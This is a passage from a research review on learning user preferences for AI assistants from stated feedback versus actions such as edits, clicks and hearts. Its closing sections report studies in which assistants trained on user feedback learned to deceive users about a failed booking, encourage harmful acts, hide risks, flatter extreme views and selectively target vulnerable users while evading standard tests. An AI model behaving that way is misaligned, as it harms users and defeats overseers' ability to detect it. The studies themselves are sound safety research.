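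The same idea works with actions. In *RLPF* (2024), a model summarises a user's past activities, and a second language model uses the summary to predict what the user did next. The summariser receives a reward when the prediction is right, plus a separate reward that depends on the summary's length. The main difference from PLUS is that the summary is used to predict someone's future activities rather than the answers they prefer, and these may require quite different summaries.

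*P-GenRM* uses a user's earlier choices between answers, and any preferences they have written down, to write a description of the user and criteria for judging answers. The paper calls the earlier choices "implicit" signals, but this report counts them as stated preferences. For each new request, the model infers what the user would want in that situation, writes a weighted list of criteria and scores the candidate answers. The same person can therefore get different criteria for a message written while driving and for a philosophical discussion.

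Training has three stages. The model first imitates example evaluations. It then learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for ranking the preferred answer first and up to 0.5 for criteria that match the user's stated ones. The final stage adds increasingly difficult pairs.

When the finished model is in use, it can write several evaluations for one user and average their scores. It can also average scores based on the preferences of similar users and add the two averages. The table shows how often versions based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the answer that the user had preferred:

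| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, an earlier personalised model | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 for this user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| P-GenRM, 32 for this user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 for this user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

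Evaluations from similar users worked poorly on their own. Adding eight of them to the user's own 16 helped, but so did writing 16 more for the same user. The difference between those two results is within the margin of error, though the mixed version needs fewer evaluations. Even the best result on PRISM was less than five points above the shared model, which used no information about the individual.

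### Accurate predictions that don't improve the answers

These accuracy figures measure how well a reward model ranks finished answers, but users need the assistant to write better ones. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether the first leads to the second. They used reward-guided decoding, in which a personal reward model influences each word as the language model writes. Given request x and the text so far, the system picks the next word v with the highest value of

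log π(v | x, text so far) + λ r_u(v | x, text so far)

where λ sets the strength of the reward model's influence. This avoids training a separate language model for every user.

The main test used researchers' abstracts and the titles they had written for them. Each reward model had to tell the real title from that of a similar paper. The system then wrote its own title, which Rezk and colleagues compared with the real one using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. These are the results for a language model with seven billion parameters:

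| Method | Picks the real title | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.46 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 45.96 |
| LoRE, a personalised reward model | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| LoRE-Alt, the same with different training | 85.0% | 41.07 |
| Examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | – | 47.42 |
| The same, choosing relevant examples | – | 48.90 |

A gap of almost 20 points in reward-model accuracy made no difference to the titles, and LoRE-Alt, one of the two most accurate reward models, led to worse titles than no personalisation. Putting examples in the prompt worked best. The shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9 per cent of the time, so evaluating a system with its own reward model would have been very misleading.

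The ranking test may have been too easy because the wrong title came from another paper. A model could often pick the right one by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author's style. Word overlap with the real title is also only a rough measure of what the author would like. The study covers reward-guided decoding but not best-of-N selection or fine-tuning for each user.

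Reward-guided decoding did better on a simpler task, in which users preferred one of two styles of summary. Rezk and colleagues found that, with LoRE, the combined score above ranked the preferred summary first about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 65 per cent for the language models alone. On PRISM, however, the shared reward model (64.5 per cent) was more accurate than every personalised one, including an adapted version of PReF (62.7 per cent).

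*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers. For each pair, a language model wrote one answer that met a particular user's criteria and another that deliberately ignored them. No reward model scored above 76 per cent in any of the three subject areas. The best was Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers.

The low scores are less surprising given that the standard test gives the models no information about the user. The models could still beat chance partly because the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Adding the user's raw history made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded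 the original level.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that scored higher on their benchmark led to better answers from the systems using them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both figures were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six reward models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

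An action-based reward model could fail in the same way. One that accurately predicts how much a user will edit existing drafts won't necessarily help an assistant write drafts that need less editing.

### What stated preferences leave out

People can describe their preferences in general terms without making clear what they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants had written for an ideal assistant. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted every side of an issue, while others wanted expert sources. A smaller group wanted claims that had gone through a scientific or fact-checking process, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular. An assistant that reports the expert consensus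 on a disputed question would satisfy some of them and annoy others.

Many instructions also had conditions. Some people, for example, didn't want the assistant to sound human unless they asked it to. A comparison between two answers records which one the person preferred, but not when the other would have been better. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale see this as a basic limitation of binary comparisons. Actions don't record such conditions directly either, although a log may show the different situations the user acted in.

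Chen and colleagues compared what PRISM participants said was important to them with how they later rated answers. Both are stated preferences, but the priorities are general, while each rating concerns a particular text. People who valued an attribute such as factuality tended to give higher ratings to models that others found strong in it. However, their priorities gave little information about concrete features. Length had the strongest link with ratings of any feature measured (5.6 points on a 100-point scale per standard deviation), and the survey had no question about it.

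Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings. This suggests that when the user says she likes thorough answers but keeps pasting the short ones into her work, the assistant would do better to ask whether she wants this kind of reply to be shorter, instead of how much she values thoroughness.

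General statements do let people think beyond the task in front of them. Someone can say they want to learn a subject even if they usually take the quick answer. Such statements can also be stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

Rating an answer involves less reflection than writing instructions. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations (those with excessive agreement or flattery), even after the researchers accounted for length. Few people would ask for sycophancy in their instructions.

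### Consent and privacy

When an assistant asks a user to compare two answers, the user knows that it is collecting feedback and can decline. A log of edits or clicks builds up without a similar prompt. Users who agree to use an email assistant have not obviously agreed to let it model their habits.

People seem to find personalisation more acceptable when it relies on feedback they give deliberately. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalising an assistant. Methods that used deliberate input, such as ratings and written preferences, averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that inferred preferences from other information averaged 52.5. Chat history was in the middle, because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. Physiological responses and psychological characteristics were among the least acceptable sources. These participants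 had joined two paid studies and let researchers link their answers, so they may be more comfortable with data collection than most people.

Actions can also reveal more than a reward model needs. An edited email may contain a colleague's name or a medical appointment, and *Echo* had to filter passwords out of its logs of developers' code. By contrast, the reward-features model can learn from comparisons labelled only with anonymous rater numbers. Stated preferences can still be sensitive, especially those about politics or religion, and so can a written summary of the user. Letting users read and delete the summary would give them some control.

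### Both kinds of feedback from the same people

Experiments that train on both actions and stated preferences from the same users seem to be rare. The closest is *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which tracked people's mouse movements and gaze while they read two answers and chose between them. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, used this behaviour to predict the choices. Reading time was among the most useful inputs, because people tended to spend longer on the answer they liked. Adding the identity of the user or of the language model that wrote the answer didn't improve the predictions further.

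This is good evidence that behaviour contains information about preferences, but it can't show which kind of feedback is better, because the experiment treats the stated choice as the correct answer. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment had the opposite bias, because it used both earlier choices and written instructions from the same people but measured success by predicting further choices by those people.

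A fair comparison would use the same users, language model and kinds of request for both types of feedback. Suppose an email assistant offers two drafts for a random half of requests and asks the user to compare them. For the other half, it offers one draft and records the user's edits. Researchers could then train two reward models that are identical except for their data. Because recording edits takes almost no extra effort from users, researchers would need to run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of data points and once with equal amounts of extra user effort.

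Each reward model would then choose among the same candidate drafts for new requests, without users knowing which model had chosen. Measuring success is harder, because edit distance would favour the model trained on edits and ratings would favour the one trained on comparisons. Researchers could report both and add a measure that neither model was trained on, such as whether the recipient had to write back to ask what the email meant.

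### Combining the two

A small number of ratings can help developers interpret a much larger log of actions. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) takes this approach with AI overviews, the written answers that search engines show above their results. It predicts users' satisfaction from how they viewed the overview and the other results, what they clicked and what they searched for next. A click on another result might mean the overview was inadequate or that it made the user curious, and satisfaction ratings can help distinguish these cases.

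*UXBench* uses dislikes in a similar way. It examines what users did around the time they clicked the dislike button, and derives two rules for finding dissatisfaction in conversations where nobody clicked it. However, people who use the button are unusual, and others may express dissatisfaction differently.

A single reward model can also use comparisons and actions for different purposes. The reward-features model could learn φ, the features that matter to people in general, from paid raters' comparisons. It could then learn w_u from a user's own edits, counting each edited version as preferred to the draft. This would avoid asking every user a long series of questions. Jin and colleagues' user-based rewards already take a roughly similar approach, giving an existing reward model a persona based on the user's earlier conversations.

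A third option is to multiply the probabilities of all the signals, as Jeon and colleagues propose, with a higher β for careful comparisons than for casual actions. A new user's first few answers would then outweigh her actions until enough actions had accumulated. But actions often share a cause. If a user picks the short answer 50 times during a busy month, the formula counts this as 50 independent pieces of evidence, which would outweigh almost anything she had said. Developers could limit the total weight of actions from similar situations, and have the assistant ask a specific question when a user's actions and stated preferences conflict.

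## When an action is poor evidence of what a user wants

How much weight to give an action depends on how often it misleads and whether the errors cancel out. A longer log reduces the problem if people occasionally copy an answer by accident, but it only makes a reward model more confident in the wrong conclusion if they regularly click on things they regret. Inferring goals from behaviour always requires assumptions about how people choose (see the second section), but many errors have specific causes that developers can measure and partly correct.

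### Noise in follow-up messages

When a user writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", the previous answer evidently lacked something. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how much a model can learn from messages like this. They labelled every user message after the first in 74 conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly try out and compare chatbots, and 34 from WildChat.

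The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of the 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations. Nearly all of this feedback was negative, under a broad definition that includes rephrased requests and requests for missing information as well as complaints.

The feedback was also hard to recognise. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained it (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but GPT-4o-mini, using the researchers' improved prompt, found only 36 per cent of it, and 39 per cent of the messages the model flagged contained no feedback.

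Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and users praised the model when it complied. Training a model to repeat praised answers would therefore reward some harmful ones. Refusals explained few of the complaints, since they made up less than 3 per cent of responses whether users reacted well, badly or not at all.

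Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had led to complaints, either from the request alone or with the complaint as well. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 conversations of each kind and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat data (higher is better):

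| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the complaint taken into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped both models on MT-Bench's short questions but hurt both on WildBench's harder ones. With LMSYS data, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench.

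The researchers offer two explanations. The extra information may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

The second explanation fits the way the training works. The new answer satisfies both the request and the complaint, but the training example pairs it with the request alone. If the complaint was about an unlabelled axis, the model learns to label axes, which is a good habit, but if a user asked for a poem and then complained that it wasn't about her dog, the model learns to put dogs in poems. A separate comparison on LMSYS also supports this explanation. A reward model given only the original request preferred the answer that used the complaint in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent when it was also given the complaint.

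SLIFT, described earlier, deals with this by separating fixes that the original request required from optional refinements. Ignoring the content of feedback and using only whether it was positive or negative is a risky alternative. When Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna that way, its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

### Temptation and habit

Sometimes the action is clear but the user regrets it. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15 per cent of the time.

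*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. A host who treats eating as proof of enjoyment could refill the bowl out of kindness and make things worse.

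Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user views a series of items, such as videos. While the reflective self remains interested, each item is worth v to it on average, but takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, an item tempts it, and the user continues to the next item without considering whether to stop.

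The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. This gives

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
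| Starting point | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More tempting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same number of views, but the user gains in one and loses in the other. A developer who sees only session length can't tell them apart. If p rises above 2/3 in the last row, the expected benefit becomes negative. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the user stops coming, and the average drops from four items to none. The developer would see viewing grow steadily until the user suddenly left.

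In this model, users can benefit from more tempting videos if those videos are also more enjoyable. Suppose v is 2 + 2p and q stays at 1/2. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the benefit rises from 2 to its maximum of 3, and the session lengthens from two items to three. Beyond that point, the benefit falls while sessions keep getting longer. They peak at about 7.4 items, when p is about 0.84 and the benefit is zero.

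The developer in this model wants to help the user but causes harm by misreading the data, so better intentions would not prevent it. An assistant could have the same problem if its reward model scored conversations by their number of messages. Ending every answer with a hard-to-resist offer of one more fact would raise the score whether or not the user was glad to have stayed.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting a small amount of other data to learn which kind of content a platform has. Return visits could be used, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to come back. But they show only that the expected benefit is above zero, so they wouldn't distinguish a benefit of 1 from a benefit of 3. Developers could also ask a sample of users whether they were glad they stayed.

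The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate p for any real service. It also assumes that the reflective self's judgement is the one that counts. That is plausible for someone who wants to stop scrolling at midnight, but less so for someone who enjoys football and thinks they ought to prefer documentaries.

### Engagement and stated wishes on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Participants saw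 the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. If ratings were normally distributed, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52 per cent of the time. For political tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent ones. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

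The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading these tweets. One possible reason for the gap between engagement and ratings is that users give in to temptation. Another is that engagement is ambiguous, since an angry reply counts as engagement even when the user wishes the tweet had never appeared.

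Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, made up of the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones reduced hostility considerably without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side.

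The simulated feed had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covers a single moment for each feed. The study is still unusually direct evidence that a reward based on engagement can raise use while adding very little that users say they value.

### Correcting for what the system showed

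People can only act on what a system shows them, so a log partly records the system's own earlier decisions. Suppose an assistant handles 500 quick tasks and 500 research questions. It usually gives short answers to the first and long answers to the second:

| Request | Length of answer | Answers given | Answers copied | Share copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick task | Short | 450 | 270 | 60% |
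| Quick task | Long | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Research question | Short | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Research question | Long | 450 | 90 | 20% |

Users copied long answers more often than short ones for both types of request. Overall, though, they copied 55 per cent of the short answers and 25 per cent of the long ones, because the assistant gave most of its short answers in response to quick tasks, where people copy a lot. A reward model that ignored the type of request would therefore strongly favour short answers.

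The correction divides each copy by the probability that the assistant would give an answer of that length to that kind of request. For short answers the total is 270/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 350, and for long answers it is 35/0.1 + 90/0.9 = 450. Out of 1,000 requests, this gives estimated copying rates of 35 per cent if every answer were short and 45 per cent if every answer were long, which is the right order. In general, the estimate for option y over n requests is

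(1/n) Σ cᵢ / P(y | xᵢ)

where the sum covers the requests that received y, cᵢ is 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 otherwise, and P(y | xᵢ) is the probability of giving y in response to request xᵢ.

Maghakian and colleagues use almost the same weights in interaction-grounded learning. Their algorithm weights each record by 1/(K · P(a | x)), where K is the number of items the system could have shown. The weighted log then resembles one from a system that picks items uniformly at random. They need this because their method assumes that users are usually indifferent, which is less likely when a good recommender has chosen the items.

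The correction works only if the system varies what it shows, and small probabilities make the estimate unstable. Each of the five copied short answers to research questions counts as ten, and at a probability of 0.01 each would count as a hundred. Developers can cap the weights, which steadies the estimate but leaves some of the original bias.

The developers also have to record the probability that the system displayed each item, which outsiders usually can't obtain, as with the advertising data in ALPHA. Users don't always notice what is displayed, so an answer below the edge of the screen needs a further correction, based on an estimate of how often people scroll down.

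### Changing interests and shared accounts

An action can also be good evidence of what the user wanted at a different time, or of what someone else wanted. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, analysed three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They sorted what each user had interacted with into categories. On average, only 37 per cent of the categories from any two consecutive days appeared on both days. Some of this variation probably reflects what Kuaishou recommended.

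Old actions still matter, though. In a sample of 180 purchases and similar events, over 60 per cent depended on something the user had done or seen more than three days earlier. A developer could gradually reduce an action's weight as it ages. With a half-life of 30 days, for example, a choice from 60 days ago would count a quarter as much as one from today. Topics probably need a shorter half-life than general preferences, which had changed little after two years among the returning PRISM participants.

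Shared accounts mix the actions of several people. If a parent who likes detail and a child who needs simple answers use the same account, a personalised reward model may learn preferences that suit neither. Developers could try to separate the users by their behaviour. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) found that the website names from one short session were often enough to identify the person among more than 2,000 others. Telling two family members apart should usually be easier. However, the same technique could identify people in supposedly anonymous logs.

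### How well models predict particular people

PCogAlign's reward model relies on predictions of what a user will do, and nobody compared those predictions with real behaviour. Other researchers have compared such predictions with what people do, mostly in shopping and online activity.

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to record 51 Amazon customers, then asked language models to predict each person's next step, including the exact button or search words. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models for the same task on data from 52,137 shopping sessions. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave models the background, experience and general privacy attitudes of 1,000 people, and asked them to predict each person's questionnaire answers about what data they would share with chatbots and other AI systems.

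In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' *Words or Deeds* (2026), 42 students played a game against AI agents. Each side could cooperate or betray the other. The students could talk to the agent before each decision and often told it what they would do. Eight language models later predicted the students' decisions. The browsing study also tested predictions of the next website a person would visit.

The table compares the language models with simpler methods:

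| Prediction | Language models | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Next shopping step (*OPeRA*) | 22.1% | – |
| Next shopping step (*Shop-R1*) | 27.7% | About 27%, by always predicting that the shopper leaves |
| Answer about sharing data (*PrivacySIM*) | 40.4% | Higher, by always giving the most common answer |
| Decision after a stated intention (*Words or Deeds*) | 74% | 73%, by believing every statement |
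| Next website | 80.2% | 79.4%, with a method that uses no language model |

The *Words or Deeds* figure is an average over eight models, while the other figures are the best from each study. The comparison with the most common answer in *PrivacySIM* somewhat disadvantages the language models, because that answer came from training data they did not have.

In *Shop-R1*'s detailed results, the trained model was right 82 per cent of the time when the shopper left, but less than 8 per cent of the time for clicks and for searches. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that shoppers left in about 27 per cent of the test cases. The smallest model also scored 27.7 per cent, mainly by predicting departures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and had designed their rewards to discourage it. Their method improved on ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 16.8 per cent, but mostly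 by predicting departures better.

The models in *OPeRA* made the opposite mistake and rarely predicted that a shopper would leave. Shoppers left in 40 of the 902 test cases. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted five of these departures, DeepSeek-R1 one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 none. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that language models lean towards completing the purchase, as an agent would, while real shoppers often give up. A detailed description of the shopper's personality and habits didn't help GPT-4.1 predict the exact step, as it scored 21.5 per cent with the description and 22.1 per cent without. Both scores are still far better than picking a button at random.

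The models in *OPeRA* date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but size alone may not be enough, since Flemings and Annavaram found negligible gains from larger models or more reasoning. In the Kuaishou study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44.6 overall across several kinds of prediction. Three people who read the same kind of information averaged 56.1 on a sample of the tasks, so the logs contained information the model missed.

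A person's own history helped considerably. Given a case in which a Kuaishou user acted and one in which they didn't, Qwen3-235B ranked the first higher 67 per cent of the time when it had that user's history. The figure was 52 per cent without the history and 49 per cent with somebody else's, both close to chance. Balepur and colleagues similarly found that past behaviour close to the task predicted researchers' choices better than their descriptions of themselves. PCogAlign has only a description of each person, with no record of their past behaviour.

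### When the user says what they will do

In *Words or Deeds*, models given only the record of earlier decisions ranked a cooperative decision above a betrayal 80 per cent of the time. Adding everything the students had said made no detectable difference to this figure.

The apparent stability hid two large, opposite changes. When the models saw the conversation before a decision, their accuracy rose from 76 to 95 per cent in rounds where the student kept their word, and fell from 65 to 17 per cent where the student broke it. The models mostly predicted that students would do what they said. When a student announced an action they had not yet taken in that game, the models gave it a 69 per cent chance, but it happened only 40 per cent of the time.

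Zhang, Ma and colleagues corrected this by giving the models a list of what each student had said in earlier rounds and then done. The average prediction for these unfamiliar announcements fell from 69 to 40 per cent, exactly the observed rate. An assistant could keep a similar record. If a user often says "I'll read the full version later" and never opens it, the assistant should give little weight to the next such promise.

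The students had a reason to mislead the agent, because a false promise could win them points. Most people have less reason to deceive an assistant that works for them. They may still be too optimistic about their own plans, which would have a similar effect on predictions.

### What this means for rewards based on predictions

A reward model has to choose between answers, and a model can predict users' actions accurately without being able to do that. Suppose users act on 70 per cent of an assistant's answers. A model that always predicts "the user will act on it" is right 70 per cent of the time. But it makes the same prediction for every answer, so a reward model that relied on it would have to guess which of two answers was better.

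A second model is also right 70 per cent of the time, but equally often for good and bad answers, with independent errors. Given one good and one bad answer, it predicts both reactions correctly in 49 per cent of cases and both wrongly in 9 per cent. In the other 42 per cent, it predicts the same reaction to both and has to choose at random, which is right half the time. It therefore picks the better answer in 70 per cent of cases. The two models have the same accuracy, but only the second is useful as a source of rewards.

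*Words or Deeds* comes closest to testing this difference, because each student played against five agents with different personalities. Students cooperated with the agreeable agent in 70.6 per cent of rounds and with the extraverted one in 54.5 per cent. The models predicted 64.5 and 63.1 per cent, which is the right order but shrinks the gap from 16.1 points to 1.4. Random errors could easily reverse a gap that small in a single comparison. Averaged over all the agents, the predictions were off by only 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the problem. The agents differed in their decisions as well as their manner. The study also used open models without step-by-step reasoning, so other systems might respond more to such differences.

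The Kuaishou study found that models also simulate users who are too similar to each other. Among real users, behaviour varied only 0.29 times as much within one person's history as between people. For simulated users the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87, which made them much harder to tell apart. Rewards based on such predictions would pull every user's assistant towards the same average person.

The simulated users also overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 per cent. If this bias affects all answers equally, comparing them cancels it out, so it matters more when a system needs an actual probability. In the earlier example of the running shoes, an agent should buy without asking only if it is more than 95 per cent sure it has the right pair. If an overoptimistic model gives 96 per cent when the true figure is 60, the agent will buy the shoes with an expected score of −0.6, when asking would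 have scored 0.8. Training a policy on flawed predictions adds further errors, which the next section covers.

Making simulated users sound more realistic doesn't necessarily make them act more like real users. When *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave models examples of a real user's past messages, 11 of 12 models produced messages more like the real ones. But only three of the ten models with complete feedback results got better at reproducing when the user would give explicit feedback, and the average score fell slightly.

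Chat training may be part of the cause. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that chat models write like a helpful assistant and rarely produce the ambiguous, resistant or off-topic messages that real people write. The paper favours models trained to predict text but not to chat, guided by samples of the user's own conversations.

Developers with real users can check a model's predictions directly by varying the answers at random, as described in the previous section. If 40 per cent of users act on one version of an answer and 30 per cent on another, a useful model should predict a gap of about ten percentage points, even if it gets both percentages wrong. Repeating the test for different groups would show whether the model also captures how people differ.

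## What happens when a system is trained to produce the actions it is scored on

A user's action can be good evidence of what they want and still be a bad training target. If people copy good answers more often than bad ones, a record of copying helps developers tell which answers were good. But if developers train a policy with a reward that depends only on copying, they reward anything that leads to copying, whether or not it helps the user. The policy might get that reward by serving the user's goal better, or by changing what the user believes, feels or wants so that they copy more.

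Suppose an assistant earns one point for each copied answer, and its user wants to learn a subject. If it gives long, thorough answers, she copies half of them. If it instead gives short answers and spends the first ten requests persuading her that the details don't matter, she copies only 30 per cent of those ten answers, but is then content with short answers and copies 80 per cent of them. As in the second section, a long answer is worth 2 to someone who wants to learn, and a short one is worth 1.

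| Over 100 requests | Answers copied | Value by her original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough answers throughout | 50 | 100 |
| Persuasion, then short answers | 3 + 72 = 75 | 75 |

Persuading the user earns the assistant 50% more points than answering thoroughly, but she gets less of what she wanted. Persuasion scores higher only if training counts enough future requests. Over 16 requests or fewer, thorough answers score higher.

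### Making users easier to satisfy

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and let the preferences drift in response to what the recommender showed. Users picked items according to the standard choice model, except that β varied with their current preferences. It was highest around 270 degrees, where users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

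| Recommender | Total engagement | Value by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| The same, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to one part of the circle. Judged by their original preferences, what they chose there had slightly negative value. The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users would increase engagement. The result therefore shows that this incentive can lead a recommender to change users, but not how often that happens in real products.

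### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), language models played the users and rated an assistant's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The researchers trained it with KTO, a method that can use single rated answers instead of pairs, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

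- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for things like drug use or theft. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the risks.
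- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In these runs, every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users, most of whom gave higher ratings to responsible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to give it to them and to behave properly with everyone else. It identified them from background information in the conversation, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

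This is a form of personalisation, and it is hard to detect. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2 per cent. The assistant scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. In a version with 10 per cent vulnerable users, the researchers had the assistant write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

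No real people took part, and the simulated ratings in the advice setting depended on the assumption that users who took the harmful step had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. The result for the 2 per cent is harder to dismiss because it requires only that a few users reward bad advice.

### Meta's training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on feedback from real users. People who use Meta AI can give a response a heart, and they do so for about one response in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to win hearts, the model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation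 of 0.95.

They then trained Llama 3 70B for helpfulness, safety and hearts together. They varied only the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

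People often put a heart on the last message of a friendly conversation, and the chatbot learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

The goodbyes are the most visible flaw but probably explain little of the gain in hearts. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. At that rate, the 20,800 extra goodbyes per million responses would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the main change. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

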